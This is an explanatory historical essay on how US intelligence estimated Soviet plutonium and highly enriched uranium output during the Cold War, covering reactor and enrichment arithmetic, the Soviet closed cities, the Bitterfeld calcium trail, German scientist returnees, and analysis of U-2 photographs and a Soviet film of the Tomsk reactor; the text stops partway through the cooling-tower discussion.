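# How accurate were US intelligence estimates of Soviet plutonium and enriched uranium production?

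## Plutonium, enriched uranium and the Soviet plants that made them

From the end of the Second World War until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, US intelligence agencies kept a running estimate of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the country had made. These are the two fissile materials used in nuclear weapons, which means they can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Moscow published nothing about its output, and few people inside the program knew the figures. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by the physicist Oleg Bukharin, cites a man who ran the plutonium purification shop at the first Soviet production complex and did not know how much plutonium was in the boxes he sent on. Even after he became the plant's chief engineer, only the director saw the production plans. US analysts therefore worked from reports by German scientists who had returned from Soviet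 laboratories, photographs from aircraft and satellites, the electric power flowing into a plant, and a radioactive gas in the air.

Historians can now check part of that work against two reconstructions by independent researchers. Russia has released many documents from its plutonium program (NTI, *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition*, 2024), but it has never declared how much fissile material the Soviet Union made for weapons. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) estimates about 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, including 15 tonnes made after production for weapons ended in 1994. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) estimates about 1,250 tonnes of 90 percent enriched uranium. Both estimates have margins of error.

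Analysts outside China now face a similar problem in estimating how many AI accelerators (the chip packages that train and run AI models) Chinese companies produce.

### Why the tonnage mattered

The US government wanted the figures to judge how hard the Soviet Union could strike. Analysts could see bombers and missile silos in photographs, but rarely warheads. Every warhead needs fissile material, so the amount of material limits the number of warheads. Bukharin explains that if analysts also knew something about Soviet warhead designs, they could estimate the size and make-up of the whole stockpile.

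Each nuclear weapon needs little fissile material. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010), the Nagasaki bomb held 6 kilograms of plutonium and the Hiroshima bomb about 60 kilograms of uranium. Later designs need less. The US government has declassified that 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a weapon. Most modern warheads contain both materials, and the panel's rough average for US and Soviet warheads of the 1980s is 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms per warhead, an error of one tonne in a plutonium estimate changes the maximum number of warheads by 250.

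### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits in a reactor, it releases heat and two or three neutrons. One neutron has to split another uranium-235 nucleus to keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs many of the others and becomes uranium-239, which decays to neptunium-239 and then, within days, to plutonium-239.

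A reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces in megawatts, determines how much plutonium it makes. Each fission releases nearly the same amount of energy, so the heat indicates the number of fissions, which determines how many spare neutrons there are to make plutonium. For the largest Soviet production reactors, Diakov calculates about 0.87 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day (one megawatt of heat sustained for a day). A reactor running at 1,900 megawatts therefore makes about 1.65 kilograms a day, or roughly 500 kilograms in a year with 300 days of operation at that power. The International Panel on Fissile Materials simulated several reactor types and found that output scaled with total power and depended little on how concentrated that power was in the core.

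Engineers can raise a reactor's power after building it, which makes its output harder to estimate from outside. The first Soviet production reactor, Reactor A, started in 1948 with a design power of 100 megawatts. From 1965 it averaged 900 megawatts. Cooling and corrosion limited its power, and engineers raised those limits by using more water, better aluminum alloys, and nitrogen instead of air around the graphite core. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb program, had proposed running Reactor A at 170 to 190 megawatts in winter but only 140 to 150 in summer, when the cooling water was warmer.

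Weapon-grade plutonium, which is nearly all plutonium-239, comes from fuel that spends only a short time in the reactor. Plutonium-239 that stays there longer can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which emits neutrons on its own and can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early. The big Soviet reactors discharged fuel after about 42 days at full power, when each tonne of uranium held only some 420 grams of plutonium. The Soviet plants therefore had to process about 1,200 tonnes of fuel a year to get 500 kilograms of plutonium from one reactor.

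That processing step is called reprocessing. Operators behind heavy shielding dissolve the irradiated fuel in nitric acid and extract the plutonium with a solvent. Dissolving the fuel also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. According to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*, the Soviet separation plant vented all of it through the stack. By Diakov's account, about 13 percent of the plutonium was lost to waste in the early 1950s, and 3 to 5 percent by the mid-1960s, so the amount of usable plutonium was smaller than the reactors' output.

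Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that raises a warhead's yield, also complicated the estimates. Reactors make it with the same spare neutrons that produce plutonium, so more tritium means less plutonium. One of the early Soviet reactors, AV-3, made both in its first years. US analysts could not tell from a reactor's heat how its operators divided the neutrons, so they counted the two products together in a single unit, plutonium equivalent.

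### How a plant enriches uranium

The other route to a bomb is to raise the share of uranium-235. Uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons use about 90 percent. The two kinds of uranium are chemically almost identical and differ by about 1 percent in weight, so a plant has to separate them by weight.

Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium by pumping uranium hexafluoride, a gas, through porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass slightly more easily, but the gain at each barrier is only a few tenths of a percent, so the gas has to go through thousands of them. The pumping takes a great deal of electricity. A gas centrifuge spins the same gas so fast that it presses against the wall with more than 100,000 times the force of gravity, and the heavier molecules gather closer to the wall. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity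 that diffusion needs for the same enrichment. All four big Soviet plants began with diffusion and later switched to centrifuges, which the Soviets long kept secret from US intelligence.

Whatever the machine, engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. A plant takes in feed, usually natural uranium, and splits it into an enriched product and a depleted waste stream, the tails. The share of uranium-235 left in that waste is the tails assay. For F kilograms of feed, P of product and T of tails, with uranium-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_T:

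SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x/(1 − x)]

As a rule of thumb, 200 SWU make one kilogram of 90 percent HEU. The exact figure depends on the tails assay, which is the concentration of uranium-235 left in the waste. At 0.3 percent, a kilogram takes about 193 SWU and 218 kilograms of natural uranium. At 0.2 percent, it takes about 227 SWU but only 176 kilograms of natural uranium. A manager with plenty of uranium can thus get about 18 percent more HEU from the same machines by raising the tails assay from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, without changing how the plant looks from outside.

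Researchers still do not know the Soviet tails assays. Podvig assumes 0.3 percent for diffusion and 0.25 percent for centrifuges, while published reports range from 0.2 to 0.36 percent. He also assumes that the plants were fed uranium recovered from reprocessing, which contains slightly less uranium-235 than natural uranium. With these assumptions, he calculates about 211 SWU per kilogram.

The first Soviet diffusion plant could do roughly 10,000 SWU a year, enough for about 50 kilograms of HEU. By 1962, capacity at the same site had reached about 1.8 million SWU a year, enough for 9 tonnes if all of it had gone into weapon-grade material. By Podvig's figures, about a third of the separative work that Soviet plants did through 1987 went instead into fuel for power stations, submarines and icebreakers, and into exports.

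### Where the plants were

The Soviet government put most of this industry in closed cities in the Urals and Siberia that appeared on no map. Officials named each city after a larger town nearby and added a number. The CIA used its own names, usually taken from smaller places near the site, so one plant can appear under three different names.

| Soviet name | CIA name | Present name | Production began | Product |
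|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk-40 (later Chelyabinsk-65) | Kyshtym | Ozersk | June 1948 | Plutonium (4 reactors), tritium |
| Tomsk-7 | Tomsk | Seversk | July 1953 (enrichment), November 1955 (reactors) | HEU, plutonium (5 reactors) |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Dodonovo | Zheleznogorsk | August 1958 | Plutonium (3 reactors) |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Verkh-Neivinsk | Novouralsk | November 1949 | HEU |
| Angarsk | Angarsk | Angarsk | October 1957 | Enriched uranium |
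| Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zaozerniy | Zelenogorsk | October 1962 | HEU |

The reactor dates come from Diakov, the enrichment dates from Podvig, and the names of the closed cities from Bukharin. Angarsk was not a closed city and kept its ordinary name. In the early years, the first diffusion plant enriched uranium to only 75 percent, and a smaller site, Sverdlovsk-45, used electromagnets to raise it to 90 percent.

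Production reactors need a great deal of cooling water, which makes them hard to hide. In November 1945 Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who oversaw the project, asking to move the planned site of the first plutonium complex to Lake Kyzyltash. The original site would have needed cooling towers, and their steam would have revealed its location, especially in winter. One objection was that a pilot could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov answered that the area had many lakes of similar shape. Beria's committee agreed to the move. At Krasnoyarsk-26, the builders put the reactors in tunnels to protect them from a US nuclear attack.

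None of this kept the sites secret for good. By 1965, according to Bukharin, US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced fissile material, but identifying a plant was not enough to determine how much it made.

### From an outside sign to a number of warheads

Analysts had to estimate a diffusion plant's output of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in several steps. They used signs such as the power stations and transmission lines serving the plant to estimate how much electricity it drew. They divided that figure by the electricity needed for each separative work unit (SWU) to get the plant's capacity. They then estimated when each building had started up and when its machines had improved, and added up the years to get cumulative separative work. After subtracting the work that went into reactor fuel, they divided by the SWU needed per kilogram of HEU to get the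 tonnes of HEU produced. Dividing that total by the amount of HEU in each weapon gave a ceiling on the number of warheads.

Analysts can estimate a reactor's plutonium production from evidence such as the size of its building or the flow of its cooling water. They use this to infer thermal power, then grams of plutonium per day, then tonnes over the years, subtracting reprocessing losses and allowing for neutrons used to make tritium. Krypton-85 in the air helps them estimate how much fuel the whole country reprocessed, even if they don't know the power of any individual reactor. They can also check their estimates against uranium supply, since the plants could not use more uranium than the Soviet Union mined or imported.

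Modest errors in such a calculation can multiply into a large one. If an analyst puts a plant's capacity 20 percent too high and assumes tails of 0.3 percent when the plant ran at 0.2, the HEU estimate will be about 41 percent too high. If the analyst also assumes 20 kilograms per warhead when the true figure is 25, the warhead ceiling will be about 77 percent too high. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a total may be nearly right even when the reasoning behind it was wrong.

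The US intelligence agencies set out their formal joint judgments in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together specialists from the different agencies, prepared the NIEs on foreign nuclear programs. NIE 11-3A-54, from February 1954, forecast the Soviet program to mid-1957. NIE 11-2A-65, from May 1965, reassessed the program after the last of the four enrichment plants had opened. In these titles, 11 stands for the Soviet Union and the last two digits for the year.

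## German returnees, ore and raw materials as evidence

Until U-2 aircraft began photographing Soviet territory in 1956, US analysts had almost no pictures of the plants that made plutonium and HEU. Much of their evidence came from occupied Germany. The Soviet program bought chemicals and mined uranium in the eastern zone. It had also taken German scientists to the Soviet Union, and they wrote letters home and eventually returned. Analysts tried to work out how much uranium the Soviets could process from the chemicals and ore, and hoped to learn about sites, people and methods from the scientists.

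### The Bitterfeld calcium

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, came forward in Berlin. He reported that the plant had just started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day, and that trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon in boxes labeled for Zaporozhe in Ukraine. He thought the calcium was a "slowing agent" for making atomic explosives.

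The engineer was wrong about the purpose, but Henry Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, calls the engineer's report the lead that US analysts had been waiting for. Lowenhaupt was one of those analysts and worked in an intelligence section that moved from the wartime bomb project to the CIA's predecessor in early 1947. The section knew that the German company Auer had made uranium metal during the war by heating uranium oxide with calcium, which strips out the oxygen. It also knew that Auer's chief scientist, Nikolaus Riehl, had gone to the Soviet Union with his team.

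The analysts then had to rule out ordinary uses. By mid-January 1947 they had learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tonnes of distilled calcium a month, more than any known industry needed. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tonnes a month of 95 percent pure calcium for radio tubes and some 20 tonnes a month of calcium alloys for railroad bearings. US companies made only three to five tonnes of calcium a year for non-atomic purposes.

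Frank Spedding, a uranium metallurgist at the Ames laboratory in Iowa, explained that calcium used to make reactor fuel has to be extremely pure, because even traces of boron in the fuel absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. In late 1947 he analyzed calcium samples from Bitterfeld and found that they met US atomic standards.

The destination took longer to establish because reports variously named Leningrad, Kiev and several other places. A source with access to the firm's records eventually supplied a shipping document for three rail cars of calcium, sent on 26 July 1947 to Elektrostal, a steel town east of Moscow. British intelligence had already traced uranium ore from the Czech mines at Jachymov to the same town. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom the Soviets had flown in for a job interview, had met Riehl there and reported that he was producing uranium in quantity. Since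 both ore and calcium were going to Elektrostal, the town had to have a uranium metal factory.

The analysts estimated uranium output from the calcium used to make the metal. Each atom of uranium takes two atoms of calcium, so in theory a tonne of calcium yields almost three tonnes of uranium. Real plants yield less, and in 1948 engineers at Union Carbide, which made calcium for the US program, went through the Bitterfeld data and supplied realistic efficiencies. The analysts arrived at a little over two tonnes of uranium per tonne of distilled calcium. Bitterfeld had also drawn up plans for a matching plant in the Soviet Union. At 30 tonnes of raw calcium a month, or about 25 after distillation, that plant could supply enough calcium for 50 to 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month.

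Even before those refinements, the analysts had concluded in a summary report of June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a combined thermal power of 500 megawatts. They apparently took the size from the US reactors at Hanford, which ran at about 250 megawatts each. By a later estimate, two such reactors would need 200 tonnes of uranium to start and about 500 tonnes a year after that. At 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per tonne, they would make 100 to 200 kilograms a year.

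The analysts did not believe their own result because they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tonnes of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tonnes of uranium in reserves, which they judged too little to support so large a project. They concluded that the program was going badly.

The Soviet reactor program was in fact going rather well. Lowenhaupt recounts that US analysts learned in 1956 that the first production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, and that later reactors had brought the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. The estimate based on calcium was too high for the late 1940s and too low a few years later, but it gave the right idea of how much the Soviets meant to build.

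The analysts also misread what the calcium orders implied about timing. In November 1946 the Soviets had sent Bitterfeld purity requirements based only on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with much more realistic ones. The analysts concluded that Soviet physicists had been testing a small mock-up. In fact the first Soviet research reactor had started on 25 December 1946, about six months before June 1947, the earliest date the analysts thought possible. This error made their forecast of the first bomb too late. The United States had taken 31 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the earliest date for a Soviet bomb in the summary report. Counting from the reactor's actual start gives late July 1949, and the Soviet test took place on 29 August.

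By 1948 a British agent inside Bitterfeld was supplying monthly shipping figures box by box, and Lowenhaupt thought the Western services knew as much about the technical side of the operation as the Soviets did. They knew far less about what happened to the calcium after it crossed the border. Distillation at Bitterfeld stopped for about a year from July 1948, and the analysts guessed, probably correctly, that a Soviet plant had taken over. The shipping data ended in December 1950, when the Soviets mothballed the Bitterfeld operation.

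### Uranium ore as a ceiling

The calcium and ore figures still conflicted in mid-1949. The stockpile of distilled calcium was enough to make 1,500 tonnes of uranium metal, while the ore estimate put the probable amount at 850 tonnes and the possible amount at 1,320. The analysts compromised by assuming either one 250-megawatt graphite reactor or a heavy-water reactor.

Analysts gave the ore figure so much weight because it seemed more solid than the other evidence. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), Donald Steury traces the figure to prewar geological surveys and suggests that analysts with scientific training were more comfortable with such data than with reports from secret agents. A month after the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to his director that the estimates of Soviet domestic ore had rested entirely on geological reasoning.

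Intelligence on the mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia was better, because Western services could recruit people there. *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence* describes how easily they found agents in East Germany and infiltrated the uranium mining operations. But knowing the tonnage of ore leaving a mine is not enough to work out how much uranium the ore contains. The British learned in 1946, for example, that one ten-tonne car of Czech ore went to Elektrostal every ten days. That is about 365 tonnes of ore a year, which could contain a few tonnes of uranium or many times that, depending on the grade.

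These estimates directly affected forecasts of how many bombs the Soviets would have. In a 1948 memo to the President, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA acknowledged that its earlier figures for uranium reserves had been too low and raised its bomb forecast accordingly. It now expected at most 20 Soviet bombs in 1955 if the first was ready in 1953, or at most 50 if it was ready in 1950.

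A year later the analysts had figures for each source. A State Department memo attached to the estimate of 1 July 1949 put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tonnes of uranium oxide a year. Saxony, in East Germany, supplied 250 to 400 tonnes of that, Czechoslovakia 200 to 250, and the Soviet Union itself only about 100 to 150. The memo's author, Gordon Arneson, wrote that the Soviets were "hurriedly cleaning out the Saxony deposits" and should exhaust them in about a year.

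That forecast was badly misleading. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (NIE 11-3A-54, 1954) credited East Germany alone with at least four times the uranium that analysts had once expected the Soviets to get from all sources by 1957. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) gives an even larger figure from a later US estimate.

| Estimate | Uranium credited to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
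| June 1947 | 514 tonnes of oxide in hand, 2,200 tonnes of uranium in reserves |
| July 1949 | 1,325 to 2,150 tonnes of oxide in hand, about 2,500 tonnes of metal in total by 1957 |
| February 1954 | 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of metal from East Germany by the end of 1953, possibly as much again from elsewhere |
| Later estimate | About 130,000 tonnes of recoverable uranium by the end of 1960 |

The Soviets were willing to mine very poor ore. According to the 1954 estimate, most of the uranium from Eastern Europe came from ore that probably averaged between 0.03 and 0.3 percent uranium oxide, and only a vast amount of hand sorting could explain the output. Prewar surveys were a poor guide to what the Soviet government would mine, because cost hardly mattered to it.

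The focus on mines also led analysts to overestimate how much a uranium shortage would delay the first Soviet bomb. According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000), Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tonnes of uranium oxide in May 1945. Soviet search teams then found about 300 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, including more than 100 tonnes in barrels at a tannery. The research reactor took 46 tonnes of uranium, and Reactor A, the first production reactor, took 150. Oleynikov concludes that the captured material was enough to start both. Even the cautious figure of 850 tonnes in the mid-1949 ore estimate was more than five times what Reactor A needed for its first load.

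Even a correct upper limit on uranium supply is weak evidence of how much plutonium or HEU the Soviets produced. Ten thousand tonnes of uranium, the low end of the 1954 figure for East Germany, would yield 2 to 4 tonnes of plutonium in reactors, at 200 to 400 grams per tonne, or 46 to 57 tonnes of HEU in enrichment plants, depending on the tails assay. The Soviets could also use the same uranium first in a reactor and then in an enrichment plant, or store it unused. The first diffusion plant was so small that its capacity kept HEU output far below what the uranium supply allowed.

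The 1949 bomb forecast assumed that the Soviets would get twice as much plutonium from each tonne of uranium as the United States had been getting, by leaving the fuel in the reactor longer. Arneson wrote in his memo that if they did not, their maximum stockpile could be as little as half the figure given. In 1954 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had plenty of uranium, but the analysts had "only meager evidence" about isotope separation. They considered several courses the Soviets might have taken and used an average to calculate the weapons stockpile.

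### Following the German scientists

Analysts could not learn about enrichment from ore shipments, but some of the Germans had worked on enrichment. Soviet recruiters followed the army into Berlin in the spring of 1945. Oleynikov reports that the physicists Gustav Hertz and Manfred von Ardenne and the chemist Peter Adolf Thiessen had agreed in 1944 to go to the Soviet Union after the war. Hertz, a Nobel laureate, had separated neon isotopes by diffusion in 1932. Other scientists went for food and pay, and were promised stays of a year or two. Riehl went to Berlin with two Soviet officers for what they called a few days of discussions, and the Soviets kept him for ten years.

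The Soviets divided the Germans among several sites. The table follows Oleynikov's account.

| Group leader | Place | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Gustav Hertz | Agudzery, near Sukhumi on the Black Sea | Isotope separation, control of diffusion plants |
| Peter Adolf Thiessen | Sinop, near Sukhumi; group moved to Elektrostal in 1949 | Diffusion barriers |
| Manfred von Ardenne | Sinop | Electromagnetic separation |
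| Max Steenbeck | Sinop | Gas centrifuges, with the engineer Gernot Zippe |
| Nikolaus Riehl | Elektrostal; Sungul from 1950 | Uranium metal |
| Max Vollmer | Moscow | Heavy water |
| Heinz Pose | Obninsk, southwest of Moscow | Reactor research |
| Hans Born | Elektrostal; Sungul, near Kyshtym, from late 1947 | Radiobiology and radiochemistry |

Western intelligence worked out most of this from the mail. Soviet censors cut the letters heavily, and from 1947 every letter carried the same Moscow post box as its return address. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* says the US Army intercepted most of the letters and British analysts collated them. If families mentioned the same outbreak of scarlet fever, for example, they probably lived in the same place.

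The British located Born's group in 1951 by comparing the weather described in the letters with Soviet weather charts for the same days. After about a dozen comparisons, only one stretch of the Urals fitted them all. One letter also described a journey with a stop in a city with an underground railroad, which could only be Moscow, then a night in a large town, five hours on a train and two hours on a bus. Using timetables, the British traced the route to Kyshtym, where the first Soviet plutonium reactors stood. Former prisoners of war later confirmed the location.

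This work was mainly preparation for the scientists' return. William Burr's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (2018) explains that British and US officers tracked the Germans under the name Operation Dragon. In a second operation, Dragon Return, they secretly encouraged scientists who had gone back to East Germany to defect so that the officers could question them. The British invented both names.

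The Soviets had prepared too, and by the fall of 1952 they had taken the Germans at Sukhumi off all classified work. According to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, the first group of scientists returned in March 1955, after a "cooling-off" period of about two and a half years. Prisoners of war who had worked with them began their cooling-off in ordinary factories in 1951 and started to come home in mid-1954.

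Several of the most senior people, including Hertz and von Ardenne, did not respond to the Western approaches, but many of their staff did. Riehl defected when he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. The officers already had years of letters on file, so they could ask detailed questions. Lowenhaupt writes that they got a remarkable number of names and technical details despite the long delay.

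### What they knew about diffusion barriers

The most useful technical evidence concerned the porous barriers in the diffusion plants. In 1949 a Soviet defector described research on porous metal membranes, and analysts then found papers his former boss had published on "catalysts" made the same way, with pores about the right size for a diffusion barrier. In 1952 and 1953 CIA agents discovered that a Soviet office in Berlin was buying several million square feet of very fine nickel mesh a year. At least one shipment went to a Moscow warehouse that another defector had linked to the atomic program.

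A returned prisoner named von Maydell explained what the mesh was for. Thiessen's group had developed a barrier of nickel powder baked onto a mesh backing, and the Soviets had used it in their diffusion plants after 1950. Scientists who came back in 1955 had helped to set up the barrier factory at Elektrostal and knew how much mesh was wasted in cutting. Analysts could therefore use mesh purchases to estimate the area of finished barrier, much as they had used calcium to estimate uranium.

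Analysts still could not calculate HEU production from barrier area alone. Oleynikov reports that the first Soviet barriers worked at a gas pressure of 20 to 30 millimeters of mercury, and the German designs at up to 50. The higher pressure could raise a plant's capacity by a factor of 2 to 2.5 with no other change to its design, as long as the compressors could handle it. An analyst who knew the barrier area exactly but not the pressure could therefore still misjudge production by about that factor.

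Few Germans could help with that, because the Soviets had kept them away from production. The CIA learned from the returnees that Soviet-only teams had worked on the same problems in parallel. Those teams received the Germans' data and shared very little in return. The Soviets made at least one important exception. In October 1948 they took Hertz, Thiessen and Hertz's colleague Heinz Barwich to the first diffusion plant for more than a month, because it was producing nothing. Corrosion was consuming the uranium gas, and the operators had to replace nearly 5,000 leaking compressors.

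Those three men were hard for Western officers to reach. Hertz did not respond, and Thiessen stayed in the Soviet Union after most of the others had left. Barwich had dinner with American experts in Amsterdam in 1957 but told them he had promised the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret, and he did not defect until 1964.

Even a full account from them would have been out of date. They had seen the plant a year before it began production, and by 1962 enrichment capacity at the site was about 180 times that of the original plant. Reports from lower-ranking returnees were also dated. For example, the CIA's *German Nuclear Scientists in the USSR* (1953) includes a 1946 headcount of von Ardenne's institute. The Germans were excellent witnesses to Soviet research in the late 1940s, and their information on barriers held up well, but they could not say how much HEU the Soviet Union was making in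 1955.

German scientists who returned from the Soviet Union in 1955 helped US analysts establish where it was enriching uranium. Former prisoners had heard that German scientists visited a uranium-235 plant, but knew it only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk people drank there. The analysts had two candidates in the Urals, Verkh-Neivinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura, and favored Nizhnyaya Tura because the Soviets had built a large power station there after the war. The returning scientists correctly identified Kefirstadt as Verkh-Neivinsk, which left the power station with no obvious use. Soviet technical journals mentioned a transmission line running south from Nizhnyaya Tura, and the analysts presumed it carried electricity to the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neivinsk.

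## Estimating plutonium from images of reactors

US analysts had learned from letters and interviews where some Soviet plants were, but very little about how much they made. Photographs could help them estimate plutonium production, because an analyst who can work out how much heat a reactor gives off can calculate its output. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that he was convinced one good picture of a production reactor would lead to a much better estimate. It did, but only after months of work by photo interpreters and consultants. The Soviets had designed their plants from scratch, and much of what the pictures showed looked nothing like the American equivalent.

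### From heat to kilograms

The calculation itself is short:

plutonium (grams) = thermal power (megawatts) × days at full power × about 0.9

A reactor makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, so a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs for the equivalent of 300 full-power days a year makes about 270 kilograms. That is enough for 67 warheads at 4 kilograms each, before any losses in reprocessing.

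The 0.9 figure is the most reliable of the three, because it changes little as long as the operators remove the fuel early. If they leave it in longer, each megawatt-day yields somewhat less plutonium, because some of it fissions.

Images are most useful for estimating a reactor's thermal power. A production reactor has to get rid of nearly all its heat, usually through water. If it uses cooling towers, an analyst can count them and multiply by the heat each one can remove. If it uses a river, the analyst needs to know the water's flow rate and how much the reactor warms it. One cubic meter per second, warmed by 10°C, carries away about 42 megawatts. An image of the reactor's interior is even more useful, because the number of fuel channels sets a rough limit on power. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* uses a rule of thumb of about one megawatt per channel for an upgraded graphite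 reactor.

### Finding Tomsk

Lowenhaupt had wanted aerial pictures since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. He proposed flying a B-25 bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson rejected the plan that December. The U-2 made such flights practical, and in May 1957 an interagency committee listed the atomic sites near Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk among its main objectives in Siberia.

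The best U-2 pictures, taken from straight overhead, covered a strip only five miles wide, so the planners needed to know quite precisely where to send the aircraft. They had little information about Tomsk. A blacksmith had heard people joke that the town should be called "Atomsk". A German prisoner of war who worked as a tailor north of the city in 1949 saw some 12,000 penal laborers arrive within eight days to work in a fenced area. His supervisor told him the site would be an atomic energy plant.

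The most convincing evidence was a fur hat that a CIA officer obtained in 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. Laboratory tests found traces of slightly enriched uranium on the outside of the hat but no detectable uranium-236, so the uranium had not been through a reactor. Lowenhaupt therefore told the planners to expect an enrichment plant and centered the target on the tailor's fenced area.

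The U-2 crossed it in clear weather on 21 August 1957. The 40-square-mile complex had an enrichment plant, as the hat had suggested, but it also had reactors on its eastern edge. The mission report listed two reactors, but there were three, one already running and two under construction that would produce electricity as well as plutonium.

Analysts could not tell from the pictures how long the first reactor had been running. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* gives its start date as 20 November 1955, 21 months before the flight. A reactor making 270 kilograms of plutonium a year would have made about 470 kilograms in that time. In the spring of 1958, the analysts questioned a defector who had served in a construction brigade at the site, and he settled many of the dates.

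The pictures also showed that the plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel was unfinished, so any plutonium the first reactor had made by then was either still in its fuel or had gone elsewhere for processing.

### The film in Geneva

In September 1958, at a Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, Soviet delegates announced that their country had just started up an atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". They then showed a film about it. Lowenhaupt, in *Somewhere in Siberia*, calls this the key to understanding how the Soviets made plutonium.

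He had memorized the U-2 pictures because security rules kept him from bringing them to Geneva. The plant in the film looked like the one at Tomsk, and within seconds he had worked out where the cameraman must have stood for the opening shot. When an American scientist asked the Soviets where the reactor was, they ignored the question, supposedly because of translation difficulties.

The Soviets also did not intend to hand over the film. A group of American reactor engineers, working for a firm under contract to the CIA, went to the showings, and each watched for assigned parts of the plant. They also photographed the screen with two Leicas and very fast film, which Lowenhaupt had insisted could not be done. The Soviets eventually released portions of the film, but without most of the soundtrack and many of the more useful shots.

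The Soviets said the station would have six units. Each would use a graphite reactor loaded with 200 tonnes of natural uranium to generate 100 megawatts of electricity at 22 percent efficiency. The American experts thought the reactor design looked like the earliest ones at Hanford, the US plutonium site, but with vertical fuel tubes.

### Measuring the core

Frank McKeon of the CIA began the analysis in Washington. He had bought specialized equipment for Hanford during the war. He had no training in reactor physics, but he understood pumps and instruments. He started with the control panels, which were clearer in the photographs than the reactor. He used them to count 20 control rods, 20 safety rods and 2,100 positions for fuel rods.

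An interpreter needs at least one known length to measure anything in a photograph. McKeon spent hours looking for an object of standard size and found none. Then he noticed a fuel rod hanging against a wall, close to the windows. Another picture showed the same rod with an air vent below it, and others showed the vent together with the floor and the top of the reactor. If he could find out how far apart the windows were, the photo interpreters could use that distance to work out the scale of each picture in turn until they could measure the core.

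U-2 pictures showed that the tall part of the reactor building was 126 feet long and 89 feet wide. The interpreters subtracted 12 feet from the length for walls and eaves, which left 114 feet. Photographs of the interior suggested seven equal spaces between the steel beams along that length, so each space was about 5 meters.

This worked only if the rod hung on one of the two long walls, because the windows in the west wall were closer together. McKeon identified the wall from its shadows. They sloped downward, which suggested sunlight rather than floodlights, and at Tomsk's latitude the sun could hardly reach the inside of a south wall. He concluded that late-afternoon sun was coming through a west window onto the north wall. One window seemed to be missing there, and the aerial picture showed a square tower, probably for emergency cooling water, standing in the way.

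Using that length, the interpreters measured the core as 37 feet (about 11 meters) across and its edge as 20 feet from the north wall. If the gap on the south side was the same and the walls and eaves added 12 feet, the building would be 37 + 20 + 20 + 12 = 89 feet wide, which matched the aerial photograph.

The top of the reactor was 26 square blocks across. A circle of that width holds about 530 blocks, so 2,100 fuel rods meant four per block, spaced about 8.5 inches apart. McKeon expected a spacing close to 8 inches for a graphite reactor fueled with natural uranium, and considered the match good enough given the precision of the measurements.

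The estimate of the core's height came from one of the pictures taken in the cinema, which showed control rod dials that went up to 7.5 meters. A control rod moves the full height of the core, so the core had to be 7.5 meters tall. McKeon then divided the 200 tonnes of uranium among 2,100 fuel rods of about that length and got a diameter of roughly 1.2 inches, much like the fuel at Hanford.

He was wrong about some details, including how the control rods worked, but the count of fuel rods was very accurate. Most of the Tomsk reactors have 2,101 channels, according to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*.

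### The cooling towers and the Soviet efficiency figure

Two reactors of the same size can run at very different powers, so the analysts still had to determine how much heat this one produced. They could calculate it from information the Soviets had provided. At 22 percent efficiency, a plant that generates 100 megawatts of electricity needs about 455 megawatts of heat and must release the other 355 as waste heat.

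The cooling towers did not fit that figure. They were similar in size to towers at a coal-fired power station in downtown Tomsk, and Lowenhaupt and his colleagues knew from Soviet technical literature that each of those towers shed 200 to 220 megawatts of heat. Two would have been enough for 355 megawatts, but the 1957 pictures showed six under construction, presumably three for each of the two new reactors.

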